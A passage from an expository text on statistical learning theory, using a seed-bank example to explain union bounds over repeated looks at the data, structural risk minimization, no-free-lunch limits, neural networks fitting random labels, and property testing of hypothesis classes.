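δ_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

The kth look gets a share δ/(k(k + 1)), so the first four looks get δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and δ/20. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the first n shares add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is less than δ. By the union bound, the margins at all the looks hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

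The margin widens as the staff look more often. For a million rules and δ = 0.05, the margin at 10,000 seeds is 0.0296 for a single look. If they look at 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 seeds, it is 0.0320. Looking after every hundredth seed makes it 0.037, and looking after every seed makes it 0.042. Doubling the sample between looks therefore widens the margin only slightly compared with a single look.

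Another schedule removes δ from the margin. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) gives the bound at sample size n a share of the failure probability proportional to 1/n², whatever δ is. The choice of δ only determines where the guarantee begins, which is at n = 1/δ + 1, and the shares from that point on add up to less than δ. The guarantee starts at 21 examples for δ = 0.05 and at 1,000,001 examples for δ = 10⁻⁶.

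Because the margins hold at all looks at once, the staff may stop for any reason. *Time-uniform concentration bounds for iterative algorithms* (2025) lists this among the main advantages of such bounds, which stay valid if someone looks at the data and decides to stop early or continue past the planned sample size. A pass at the third look remains valid even if the fourth is undecided. If one look gives a pass and another a refutation, either the sample is one of the unlucky ones or some condition has failed.

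Margins shrink only because the sample grows. If the staff worry that the source drifts, they may keep only recent seeds or give old ones less weight. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) shows for a related estimator that no bounded margin can then be valid at all times. The effective sample size stays the same while new random fluctuations keep occurring, and eventually one exceeds any fixed limit.

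Choosing a parameter after seeing the data calls for the same correction. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average risk of a hypothesis drawn from a distribution that the learner may choose using the sample. Many contain a tuning parameter λ and hold for each λ fixed in advance. Choosing the λ that gives the best bound on the sample is like reporting only the most favourable of several looks at the data, and *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) points to published bounds that do this without correcting for it. *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* makes the correction by restricting λ to a list of values and assigning failure probability δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) to value k, counting from zero, as in the schedule above.

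### Moving to a richer class

If single intervals do not pass, the staff will want to try two intervals, then three. Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in the 1970s, lets them do this on the same seeds. They must fix a list of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on before they see the data.

Suppose they agree on a notation that describes every rule by a string of digits, and let H_k be the set of rules they can write with 3k digits. H_k then has at most 10^(3k) members. Three digits are enough for one cutoff, six for a window and twelve for two windows.

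1. Start with k = 1.
2. Compute the margin ε_k for 10^(3k) rules at confidence δ_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).
3. Find M_k, the lowest training error in H_k.
4. If M_k ≤ τ − ε_k, stop: H_k passes, and its ERM meets the target.
5. Otherwise, go on to k + 1.

For m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, this gives:

| k | Rules in H_k, at most | Margin ε_k | Most mistakes allowed for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | 0.024 | 762 |
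| 2 | 10⁶ | 0.031 | 689 |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 0.037 | 633 |
| 4 | 10¹² | 0.041 | 585 |
| 27 | 10⁸¹ | 0.099 | 7 |

From k = 28 the margin is above 0.10, so no later class can pass on this sample. Searching through the classes adds little to the margin, which would be 0.040 for H₄ if the staff had tested it alone. The increase can still matter in a close case, as with the best window's 700 mistakes, which were just few enough to pass earlier but are too many here. If nine digits bring the mistakes down to 640 and twelve bring them down to 560, the procedure stops at H₄.

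*The first pass is valid.* For each k, the margin ε_k fails for some rule in H_k with probability at most δ_k. The δ_k sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the margins hold for every rule in every class. If the procedure stops at H_k on such a sample, the ERM in H_k has true risk at most M_k + ε_k ≤ τ. This bound holds even though the data determine where the procedure stops, because the margins hold for all the classes simultaneously.

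The proof works for any weights that add up to at most 1, and UBC's course notes *Structural Risk Minimization* give it in that form, with 6/(π²k²) as a typical choice. SRM picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and margin across all the classes, rather than stopping at the first class that passes. If any class passes, that lowest sum is at most τ, so the rule SRM picks also meets the target.

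The condition that guarantees a pass is the same as for a single class. If some class H_j has a best-in-class risk of at most τ − ε_j − t, the procedure stops at H_j or earlier with probability at least 1 − δ. For two windows, the condition holds if the class contains a rule that errs on at most about 4.6% of new seeds.

If any class on the list contains a rule with true risk even slightly below τ, the procedure will almost certainly pass once the sample is large enough. But the staff cannot work out how large it must be, because that depends on which class contains the rule and how far the rule's risk is below τ. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this weaker property nonuniform learnability.

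Splitting the sample often works better. The staff can find the ERM of each of the first 27 classes on 5,000 seeds and test the 27 candidates on the other 5,000. The margin is 0.025 for every candidate, smaller than the SRM margin for every class except H₁. The candidates may be somewhat worse because they were chosen using half as many seeds. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that a validation set can in some ways make any class effectively small. If the staff think of a new class only after seeing why the old ones failed, they can test it on fresh seeds with the next share of δ.

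### Failing to pass is not a refutation

A rule based on moisture may still reach 10% even if none of the 27 classes passes. The staff can rule out a single class H_k if M_k is above the target by more than the allowance for one hypothesis, but H_{k+1} may still contain a good rule. The lowest training error over the whole union does not help, since it is zero on any sample with distinct readings.

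No cleverer test would help. Suppose the moisture scale is divided into 10¹² equal cells. In one world, a separate coin flip decides whether each seed germinates, so every rule errs half the time. In another, a single coin flip for each cell decides the outcome for all seeds in it, so some rule in the union is perfect, although its description is immensely long. If the readings are spread evenly, the two worlds look different only when two of the 10,000 seeds fall in the same cell, which happens with a probability of about 0.00005. A test that reliably refuted the union in the first world would therefore almost always refute it in the second, where the union contains a perfect rule. The same argument works for larger samples with more cells.

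### Why simple classes come first

A small class with uniform convergence prevents overfitting, but it may contain no good rule. SRM over a universal class always has a good rule somewhere on its list, but the margin there may be useless unless the list's order happens to suit the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude from this that it seems possible to provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, "but not both".

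Like class size in the example with functions modulo 19, the VC dimension gives no reason to prefer one order over another. Reversing the predictions of every rule in a class wherever a fixed function f equals 1 leaves the VC dimension unchanged, however strange f is. A seed bank that put such a scrambled class of windows first would have guarantees just as valid as those for ordinary windows, but it would almost certainly get no pass from the scrambled class.

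This seems to be a problem for the advice to prefer simple classes. The philosopher John Norton holds that simplicity in induction only stands in for background facts, so whether an ordering of classes is good depends on whether it matches the domain. Sterkenburg replies that preferring simple classes can be a good strategy even for someone who doesn't believe the world is simple. Whatever the truth is, someone who wants guarantees for a very rich class has to divide it into smaller classes and penalize the richer ones more.

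His main argument is about luck, which the seed bank's margins illustrate. If the staff treated the first 27 classes as one class of 10⁸¹ rules, the margin would be 0.098 for every rule. With the ordered list, the margin is 0.031 if the good rule is a single window and 0.099 if it appears only in H₂₇. The ordered list can therefore narrow the margin by almost seven percentage points, but widen it by only about a sixth of a point.

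Sterkenburg admits that a small loss doesn't help much if the margin was already too wide to be useful. In that case he relies on the early classes, whose margins are narrow whether or not the staff are lucky. Low training error in an early class is good evidence that they were lucky, and if the error is high, they go back to look for better classes. If SRM picks a rule from far down the list, that suggests the list was a poor match for the problem.

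I think this is a better argument for choosing some order in advance than for any particular order. Sterkenburg grants that the theory cannot determine the order and that he has no theorem excluding every other method. He proves that plain ERM cannot achieve nonuniform learnability on any class of infinite VC dimension, but he leaves open whether cross-validation might give similar guarantees.

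## When the sample is too small or the class too rich

With 10,000 seeds, the seed bank's list of classes stopped at H₂₇, because the margin for every later class was above 10%. Staff could get past this limit by dropping the margin, or by calculating it for a smaller class than the one they searched, but either shortcut can pass a class that misses the target. Without the shortcuts the test remains valid, but it can never pass a rich enough class.

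### Two ways to a false pass

Suppose the staff have only 50 seeds, and one rule for each of 1,000 traits. Each rule errs on 20% of new seeds, independently of the others. A rule has a 4.8% chance of making at most five mistakes on the 50 seeds, so about 48 rules will seem to meet the 10% target. If the staff compare M with τ directly, they will almost certainly pass the class. The margin for 1,000 rules and 50 seeds is 0.31, so a test that subtracts it can't pass the class.

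With 1,000 seeds, the direct comparison would give a false pass less than once in a trillion samples. Dropping the margin does the most harm when the sample is small for the class, or when L* is only slightly above the target.

Undercounting the class is harder to notice, because the staff do subtract a margin. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with their functions modulo 19. The 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b seem to form a class as small as the straight lines, but the terms x³ − 4x² came from a cubic that already fitted the observations. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, which fall into 361 such families according to their first two coefficients. For any four observations at different inputs, exactly one family contains a perfect fit. Someone who picks that family after seeing the observations will always find M = 0, even if the observations are random,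 so the margin has to be based on all 130,321 polynomials.

Reusing a validation sample has the same effect. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a statistician who draws random functions that fit the training data and tries each on held-out data until one does well. Suppose every rule guesses at random, and the staff accept the first rule that makes at most two mistakes on 20 held-out seeds. They will need about 5,000 attempts on average, and the rule they accept will still be wrong on half of all new seeds. A margin calculated for a single rule does not apply here, because the staff tested thousands of rules on the same 20 seeds.

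### How rich the class may be

The most favourable result a sample can give is M = 0. If the margin is above τ even then, the staff can skip the experiment. This puts a limit on the size of the class, which they can find by solving the margin formulas for |H|. With Hoeffding's inequality in both directions, a pass requires

ln|H| ≤ 2mτ² − ln(2/δ),

and with the bound for zero training error it requires

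ln|H| ≤ mτ − ln(1/δ).

For m = 10,000, τ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand sides are 196.3 and 997.0, so the class can have at most about 2^283 rules under the Hoeffding margin and about 2^1,438 under the zero-error bound. A rule from the larger class takes 1,438 bits to specify, or about 180 bytes, roughly the length of a sentence. A 100-megabyte neural network, like the one in Sutherland's example, would need about 5.5 billion examples to meet a 10% target, even if it made no mistakes on them.

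The table gives the limit for other sample sizes and targets, with δ = 0.05 and exponents rounded.

| Examples m | Target τ | Largest class, Hoeffding margin | Largest class, zero-error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 2^24 | 2^140 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | none | 2^140 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 2^67 | 2^717 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 2^283 | 2^1,438 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 2^1,149 | 2^2,881 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 2^2,880 | 2^14,423 |

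Using ten times as many examples multiplies the exponent by about ten in both columns. Halving the target divides the exponent by about four under Hoeffding and by about two under the zero-error bound. With 10,000 examples, the Hoeffding margin is too wide for a 1% target, even for a single rule fixed in advance.

These limits assume a perfect fit and fall quickly as mistakes on the sample increase. Under the KL bound, a class whose best rule errs on 2% of the 10,000 seeds can have about 2^735 members and still pass at 10%. The limit falls to about 2^237 members if the best rule errs on 5% of the seeds, 2^75 at 7%, and 15 at 9%.

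For infinite classes, the zero-error bound based on labellings allows a VC dimension of up to 49 at this sample size, which is enough for 24 windows with any endpoints. The general VC bound cannot handle any of these classes, because its margin is already 0.107 for single cut-offs, where d = 1. A test that can never pass may therefore reflect a loose margin rather than a rich class, so the staff should try a sharper method before giving up.

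A very large class can still be within the limit. The meter with 1,413 readings allows 2^1,413 rules, one for each way of assigning outcomes to readings. If one of them fits all 10,000 seeds, its zero-error margin is 0.098 and the class passes. Such a fit would be real evidence because about seven seeds share each reading, so if the outcomes were coin flips, the best of these rules would still get about 35% of the seeds wrong.

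### Classes that fit anything

With a finer meter that gives every seed its own reading, the class of all possible rules fits any sample perfectly, because it can produce all 2^m labellings of the m readings. UBC's course notes put 2^m into the bound on the average largest gap and get about 1.2, which is worse than the obvious limit of 1.

The zero-error bound leads to the same conclusion. With 2^m rules, its union bound is (2(1 − τ))^m, which is small only if τ is above one half. Because the class grows by one bit with each new example, the bound can't certify anything better than guessing, however large m is. For a 10% target, the bound works only if the class grows by less than about a seventh of a bit per example.

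The nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new seed the outcome of the sampled seed with the closest moisture, always has zero training error when no two readings are equal. Suppose the readings are spread evenly and a seed germinates exactly when its moisture falls within a single window. With 10,000 sampled seeds, the rule errs only near the two ends of the window, on about one new seed in 10,000. If coin flips decide the outcomes instead, it errs on half of new seeds. M is always zero in both cases, so observing M = 0 provides no evidence for one over the other.

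The refutation test remains valid but never refutes the class, because M is always zero. When the outcomes are coin flips, the class should be refuted, but the test returns "undecided" on every sample.

The rules that classify x by the sign of sin(αx) show that a class can do this with a single parameter. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives an explicit recipe. Put the i-th point at 2π/10^i and set

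α = ½(1 + the sum of 10^i over the points that should get a 0).

For three points with the labels 0, 1, 0, this gives α = ½(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 505.5. Multiplying α by each point gives the angles 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Subtracting whole multiples of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative, as required.

The recipe works for any number of points. At point j, the angle divided by π is 10^(−j) plus the sum of 10^(i−j) over the points i that should get a 0. The terms with i greater than j are even whole numbers, so they only add full turns. The term with i = j adds exactly 1 and is present only if point j should get a 0. The other terms add up to less than 1/10 + 1/9, or about 0.21. Ignoring full turns, the angle is therefore between 0 and 0.22π if the label should be 1, and between π and 1.22π if it should be 0.

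The same problem arises with ordinary readings. If they come from a continuous distribution, Kronecker's theorem on simultaneous approximation implies that, with probability 1, every possible labelling of them has some α that produces it. Someone who assumed d = 1 because the rule has one parameter would get a zero-error margin of 0.004 on 10,000 seeds. If the outcomes were coin flips, they would certify an error rate of at most 0.4% for a rule that is wrong half the time.

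Counting parameters ignores how many digits α has. In the recipe, α needs about one decimal digit per point, so the labels are written into it. If a computer stores α in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 rules, its Hoeffding margin on 10,000 seeds is 0.049, and it has no realistic chance of fitting 10,000 coin flips. The same formula can then pass a valid test at 10%.

### No free lunch

The obstacle so far has been a particular margin formula, but the no-free-lunch theorem shows that for a rich enough class, no learner of any kind can do well on every distribution. The main idea, averaging over many possible labellings, already appeared in the argument that a learnable class must have finite VC dimension. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, uses that average to show that the learner fails on one fixed distribution with a stated probability.

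Suppose the class shatters a set of 2m points. Then for any learner that sees m examples, there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in the class has zero true risk, yet the learner's hypothesis has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

To prove this, let D pick points uniformly from X, with each point's label fixed by a fair coin flip. The average error from the earlier argument, (d − m)/(2d), is 1/4 for d = 2m points, so some labelling has an average error over samples of at least 1/4. For that labelling, let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since this must be at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7.

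Because the class shatters X, it contains a hypothesis that produces the fixed labelling, so L* = 0. Hirata has checked a version of the theorem by computer in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (2026).

For the seed bank, this means that if a class shatters 20,000 points, every way of learning from 10,000 seeds has a distribution on which it misses the 10% target in at least one sample in seven. The class itself meets the target on that distribution. The learner just can't find the right member of it, and a zero training error gives no warning because every labelling of the unseen points fits the sample equally well. (Deciding whether a good member exists can take fewer examples than finding it.)

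The theorem concerns the worst-case distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a rich class may still work well on a restricted collection of distributions that suit it. But such a class has no guarantee that holds for every distribution.

### Learning well and knowing it

If the staff cannot ensure a good hypothesis, they might still want to estimate how good theirs is, using a better formula than the VC bound. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no formula using only the sample and the chosen hypothesis can do this for every learner and distribution.

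A class is estimable with accuracy ε if some function of the chosen hypothesis and the sample comes within ε of the hypothesis's true risk with high probability. The same function must work for every learning algorithm and every distribution on which some member of the class has zero error. If the class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, ε cannot be smaller than 1/8, up to a correction that vanishes as d grows.

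The proof compares two learners on a set of d shattered points with random labels:

- A lucky learner happens to favour the true labelling, and outputs it whenever it fits the sample, which it always does. Its true risk is 0.
- A guessing learner picks at random among all the labellings that fit the sample. It errs on half of the unseen points, so its true risk is at least about 1/4.

Given the sample, each labelling that fits it is equally likely to be the true one, so the lucky learner's output has exactly the same distribution as the guesser's. A formula that depends only on the sample and the output therefore cannot distinguish the two learners, and any value it gives is at least 1/8 away from at least one of 0 and 1/4.

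The frequencies with which the formula misses by about 1/8 or more on the lucky learner and on the guesser add up to at least 100%, up to the same vanishing correction, so one of them is at least 49% when d is large. Gastpar and colleagues summarize this as failure on at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. These are the combinations in the construction, with the labellings equally likely, so the figure isn't a failure rate for algorithms and datasets in use. The formula may also fail on only one of the two learners. For example, a formula that always outputs 0 is right for every lucky learner and wrong for nearly every guesser.

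A valid bound for a very rich class therefore has to be loose. Because it must hold for the guesser, it must also allow for a large error by the lucky learner. The theorem does not cover estimators that use more than the training sample, such as the error on a fresh validation sample or the method based on unlabelled data in Nagarajan (2021), *Explaining generalization in deep learning*.

A formula could also take account of how the learner works, including which labellings it favours. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such formulas face a trade-off. Their clearest example has 11 possible labels and a class of linear functions modulo 11 with d unknown coefficients. Any two of these functions disagree on 10/11 of all inputs, so a hypothesis from the class is either exactly right or almost entirely wrong.

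Suppose a learner sees n examples, fewer than d, and favours a subset of the class described by n coefficients. Fitting the sample means solving n equations in n unknowns, so some favoured function usually fits, whether or not the truth is a favourite, and the learner outputs it. If the truth is a favourite, the learner has usually found it, and otherwise its true risk is 10/11. The learner's preference therefore lets it succeed on the favoured functions, but also lets it fit the sample when it fails, so low training error doesn't distinguish the two cases. Even a formula that estimates the true risk using a complete description of the learner is off by 5/11 or more, on some distributions, over 40% of the time, while guessing 0 or 10/11 by coin flip would be wrong half the time.

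Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may interpret the results differently, for instance because a bound can be useful for the distribution at hand without being tight on every distribution. They recommend stating which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, makes both sides more precise. If the sample has at most √d/10 examples, the class has a subset such that, for any learner biased toward it, every formula's estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, averaged over a suitable family of distributions. Whether this holds for sample sizes between √d and d remains open. By contrast, a learner whose loss hardly changes when several training examples are removed does have a tight bound, because one can train it without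 those examples and use them to test it.

### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that neural networks are classes this rich in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random labels, keeping the network, its size and the training settings the same. They used CIFAR10, with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, with about 1.3 million in 1,000 classes. The figures below are for training without explicit regularization, meaning methods intended to prevent overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

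| Network and dataset | Labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 0% | 14.25% |
| small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 0% | 90.22% |
| Alexnet, CIFAR10 | true | 0% | 23.93% |
| Alexnet, CIFAR10 | random | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | true | 0% | 47.61% |
| three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | random | 0% | 89.52% |
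| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 0.47% | 40.20% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 4.80% | 99.89% |

On random labels, the networks' test errors match those of guessing. On the true labels of CIFAR10, the three networks have the same training error, but their test errors range from 14% to 48%, so M cannot rank them. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

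Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights, where d is now the number of input features, can fit any labels on n distinct points. The network first projects the inputs onto a line on which no two of them coincide. Each of n units then switches on just before one of the points and stays on for all later ones. The output at the first point depends only on the first unit, the output at the second on the first two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights one at a time to match every label. For CIFAR10 this takes about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

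None of the margins for the whole class is small enough to pass the threshold test. With 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network has a zero-error margin of about 730 on 50,000 examples, although the error itself cannot exceed 1. Yet when trained on the true labels, the network misclassifies only 14% of test images. The experiment therefore shows a limit of the certificate and does not contradict the theory.

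In the experiment, the same training procedure reached functions that fit random labels, so the part of the class it can reach is rich. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this counts against the suggestion that the effective class is simple because the algorithm reaches only a small part of the full class. They also argue that no uniform bound can work when the labels are noisy. If even the best possible rule errs with probability q, a hypothesis with zero training error has a gap of at least q between its training error and its true error, however large the sample. With the clerk who records 6% of outcomes wrongly, any class that can fit the records perfectly has an error margin of at least six points.

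Later research has mostly studied which of the many perfect fits a learner ends up with. Mücke and Steinwart (2025), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime with Application to Neural Network Learning*, prove that in certain large classes, including large networks, some hypotheses with zero training error have very good guarantees while others fail as badly as possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe double descent, in which test error first falls and then rises as a class grows, as the classical theory suggests, but often falls again beyond the size at which the class can fit the training data perfectly.

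Networks may well work because training tends to pick simple functions among those that fit, which is a popular explanation, but the staff cannot turn this tendency into a margin without an assumption about the data. For linear models, the standard training algorithm does pick the perfect fit with the smallest weights. However, Zhang and colleagues found that weight size did not track test error on handwritten digits. After one kind of preprocessing, the weight size rose from about 220 to 390 while the test error fell by half. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that the classical theorems concern simple classes, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. I find this objection persuasive as far as certificates go.

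*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks first trained on random labels sometimes did better on a later task and sometimes did worse, partly because their later layers had become too specialized. So a network that fits random labels does more than memorize them, although the labels contain no information that helps it classify new images.

### Warning signs

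The easiest check is again to fit the class to coin flips. Shuffling the real outcomes gives a less clear result. If 80% of seeds germinate, a rule that always predicts germination gets only 20% of the shuffled outcomes wrong, so the staff would have to compare the error with 20% instead of 50%.

A perfect fit to coin-flip labels also shows roughly how rich the class is. By Sauer's lemma, the probability that a class of VC dimension d can fit m such labels is at most the probability of getting d or fewer heads in m coin tosses. For m = 10,000 and d = 4,800, that is about 0.00003. A class that fits 10,000 coin-flip labels therefore almost certainly has a VC dimension above 4,800, about a hundred times the largest the zero-error bound allows at a 10% target.

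A failure to fit is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a hypothesis that fits. Alexnet fitted random labels on CIFAR10 without a penalty on large weights, but with the penalty its training did not converge. This result alone doesn't show whether the penalty shrank the class or only made the search harder.

The staff can check whether the margin is above τ before they plant anything. If it is, they need more seeds, a smaller class, a sharper bound or a separate test of one chosen rule.

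A third sign is that M is zero at every sample size the staff try. If the clerk records 6% of outcomes wrongly, about 60 of 1,000 records will be wrong, and about 600 of 10,000. A rule with no training mistakes has fit all of these errors, so the class still has spare capacity. But if the records are accurate, M = 0 at every size may mean that the class contains the true rule. The coin flips distinguish the two explanations, because a single window that fits the real outcomes perfectly will get close to half of the flips wrong, while a memorizing class will fit the flips perfectly too.

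## Deciding with fewer examples than learning needs

The no-free-lunch theorem limits what a learner can find, but the seed bank first needs to know only whether its class contains a rule that meets the target. A yes or no is much less information than a rule. An answer from few examples would be useful even without the rule, because the staff could drop a hopeless class early or pay to plant more seeds for a promising one.

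### Property testing

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, in *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, asked how to decide whether an unknown function f has a given property or is far from every function that has it. Here the property is membership in the class H. Suppose f fixes the label of every input, so that identical inputs always have identical labels. A property tester receives labelled examples and must do two things, each with probability at least 2/3:

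- accept if f belongs to H;
- reject if every member of H disagrees with f on at least a fraction γ of new inputs.

A property tester may give any answer when f is outside H but close to it. Since L* = 0 when f belongs to H, property testing is the threshold test with a gap and a target of zero. A tolerant tester must also accept functions that are close to H, so it separates L* ≤ τ from L* ≥ τ + γ, which is the decision the seed bank faces. *Fast Agnostic Learners in the Plane* (2025) traces tolerant testing to Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld. As *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) notes, a learner can use a tolerant tester that works for every τ to estimate L* by binary search.

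The obvious method is for the staff to run a learner that always outputs a member of H, then measure that member's error on fresh seeds. If f belongs to H, the error will be low. If f is far from H, every member of H has a high error, including the one the learner chose. The majority vote of three ERMs is not a suitable learner here because it can fall outside H. For a fixed γ, this method takes a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension d. The tolerant version needs order d/γ² examples to learn and order 1/γ² more to check. Goldreich and colleagues, and later Kearns and Ron, asked when a tester can use fewer examples.

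### A rich class that is easy to test

Deciding can sometimes take far fewer examples than learning. Suppose each seed has 100 yes-or-no traits, and H contains every rule that predicts germination whenever the first trait is present. The class puts no restriction on seeds without that trait, so it shatters all 2^99 of their trait combinations. Its VC dimension d is therefore 2^99, and learning it would take an infeasible number of examples.

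Testing whether f belongs to H takes 29 seeds. f violates the class only on seeds that have the first trait and fail, so the staff reject if they see such a seed and accept otherwise. If f belongs to H, they never reject. If at least 10% of new seeds are violations, the probability that 29 seeds contain none is at most 0.9^29, or just under 5%. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020) use this example, which they credit to Goldreich and colleagues, in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* to show that the VC dimension alone cannot determine how many examples testing needs.

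The lowest training error, M, also estimates L* well here, although uniform convergence fails completely. If no two sampled seeds have the same traits, M is the share of sampled seeds that violate the class, and L* is the probability of a violation. With 10,000 seeds, M therefore estimates L* about as accurately as the sample error rate of one fixed rule estimates that rule's true error rate.

This assumes that traits determine the outcome. Suppose half of all seeds have the first trait, and each seed germinates with probability 1/2 regardless of its traits. Then M is about 25%, but every rule in the class errs half the time. As in the example with 10¹² moisture cells, a sample without repeated inputs can't reveal this.

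### Why testing is usually nearly as expensive as learning

The trait class is easy because a single seed can prove that f is outside it. Blais and colleagues looked for classes where a small sample can never prove this. They define the lower VC dimension, on a chosen set of points, as the largest k for which the class shatters *every* k of those points, whereas the ordinary VC dimension requires it to shatter only some k points. If the two are equal on a set of at least 5d points, then for a small enough fixed γ every tester needs at least order d/log d examples. Unions of s moisture windows qualify because they can label any 2s distinct readings in every way. Halfspaces, intersections of halfspaces and decision trees have similar lower bounds.

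The proof turns a tester into a method for counting the readings that occur. In an example with unions of 100 windows, d = 200 and the meter has 1,000 possible readings. For each reading, a single coin flip decides whether all seeds with that reading germinate. The staff know that every reading that occurs accounts for at least one seed in 1,000, but they don't know how many readings occur.

If at most 200 readings occur, some union of 100 windows matches all the outcomes, so the tester must accept. If at least 800 occur, Sauer's lemma limits the number of labellings the class can produce, which puts the chance that any union gets 16 or fewer of the 800 readings wrong below 1 in 100 billion. Every union then errs on more than 1.6% of new seeds, so a tester with γ = 0.016 must reject. The tester's answer therefore distinguishes the case of at most 200 readings from the case of at least 800.

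The labels don't help distinguish the two cases, since they are coin flips in both, so the tester can use only the pattern of repeated readings. If all readings were equally common, about 60 seeds would usually be enough, because they would produce about nine repeated pairs with 200 possible readings and about two with 800. But Valiant and Valiant, and later Wu and Yang, proved that uneven probabilities can hide this difference. With r possible readings, the sample must be of order r/log r, and here r = 5d.

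For some classes, testing takes a logarithmic factor fewer examples than learning. Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2026), in *Testing Support Size More Efficiently Than Learning Histograms*, consider functions that equal 1 on at most k inputs. Learning such a function takes order k/γ examples, while testing takes order k/(γ log k), times a factor of at most log(1/γ). They also show that testing this class is essentially the same problem as testing how many values a distribution takes.

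*Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, August 2026) proves that a tester for halfspaces over n features needs order (n + log(1/δ))/γ examples, as many as a learner. A tester that accepts if some halfspace fits the sample perfectly therefore uses the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor.

The proof came out of sessions with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Each example starts with n random features x, each +1 or −1. A few further features encode in binary the whole number ⌊a·x⌋ + b, where b is the example's label (+1 or −1), a is a secret vector of n numbers, and ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Anyone who knows a can recover b by subtracting a·x from the encoded number, because rounding changes the result by less than 1 and so doesn't change its sign. This calculation is a halfspace that labels every example correctly, so L* = 0.

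In a second world, the encoded number hides an unrelated coin flip b′ instead of b, and no halfspace predicts the label better than guessing. A tester with far fewer than n examples can't distinguish the worlds, because the data from the first world with key a could also have come from the second with key a + Δ, where Δ·xᵢ = bᵢ − b′ᵢ for each example i. Such a Δ almost always exists because there are fewer equations than unknowns.

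Other classes allow large savings. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, study functions that depend on only k of n yes-or-no features. Trying every set of k features and checking whether one is consistent with the sample is optimal, up to a constant, both for deciding whether such a set exists and for finding it. The sample size is of order

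(1/γ) · ( √(2^k · ln C(n,k)) + ln C(n,k) ).

With 20 relevant genetic markers out of 10,000, the expression in the outer brackets is about 12,000. The number of examples needed to learn the function itself is at least proportional to 2^20, or about a million, because each combination of the 20 markers can have its own outcome.

All these bounds count examples, but labels may take longer to get than readings. The seed bank can measure moisture in seconds but has to wait for seeds to germinate. *Active Tolerant Testing* (Blum and Hu, 2017) lets the tester collect unlabelled readings and then choose which ones to have labelled. For unions of k intervals and a fixed γ, order k readings and a constant number of labels are enough, even for the tolerant question. The lower bound of order k/log k from Blais and colleagues applies to the readings, so the staff could not take far fewer of them.

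### What knowing the input distribution is worth

The hard cases above use input distributions chosen to make testing difficult. If the staff know how the readings are distributed, on the order of √k examples are enough to test unions of k intervals. For halfspaces with n independent Gaussian features, about √n are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Kearns and Ron found that on the order of √k examples are also enough for decision trees with k leaves and uniform inputs, if the tester only has to reject functions that are far from every somewhat larger tree.

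The halfspace testers use pairs of examples to estimate the average of f(x)·f(y)·(x·y) over independent inputs x and y, where f labels each input +1 or −1. Under a Gaussian distribution with independent features, halfspaces have the highest possible average among functions with the same share of positive labels, so a low average means f is far from every halfspace.

The saving shrinks if the variance of the inputs is even slightly uncertain. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* considers Gaussian inputs whose variance in each direction is unknown but lies between 1 and 1 + θ. For any constant θ > 0, a tester needs at least order n^(2/3) examples, where n is the number of features. With a million features, that is 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The same lower bound applies to a distribution-robust tester, which may decline to answer if the inputs are not standard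 Gaussian.

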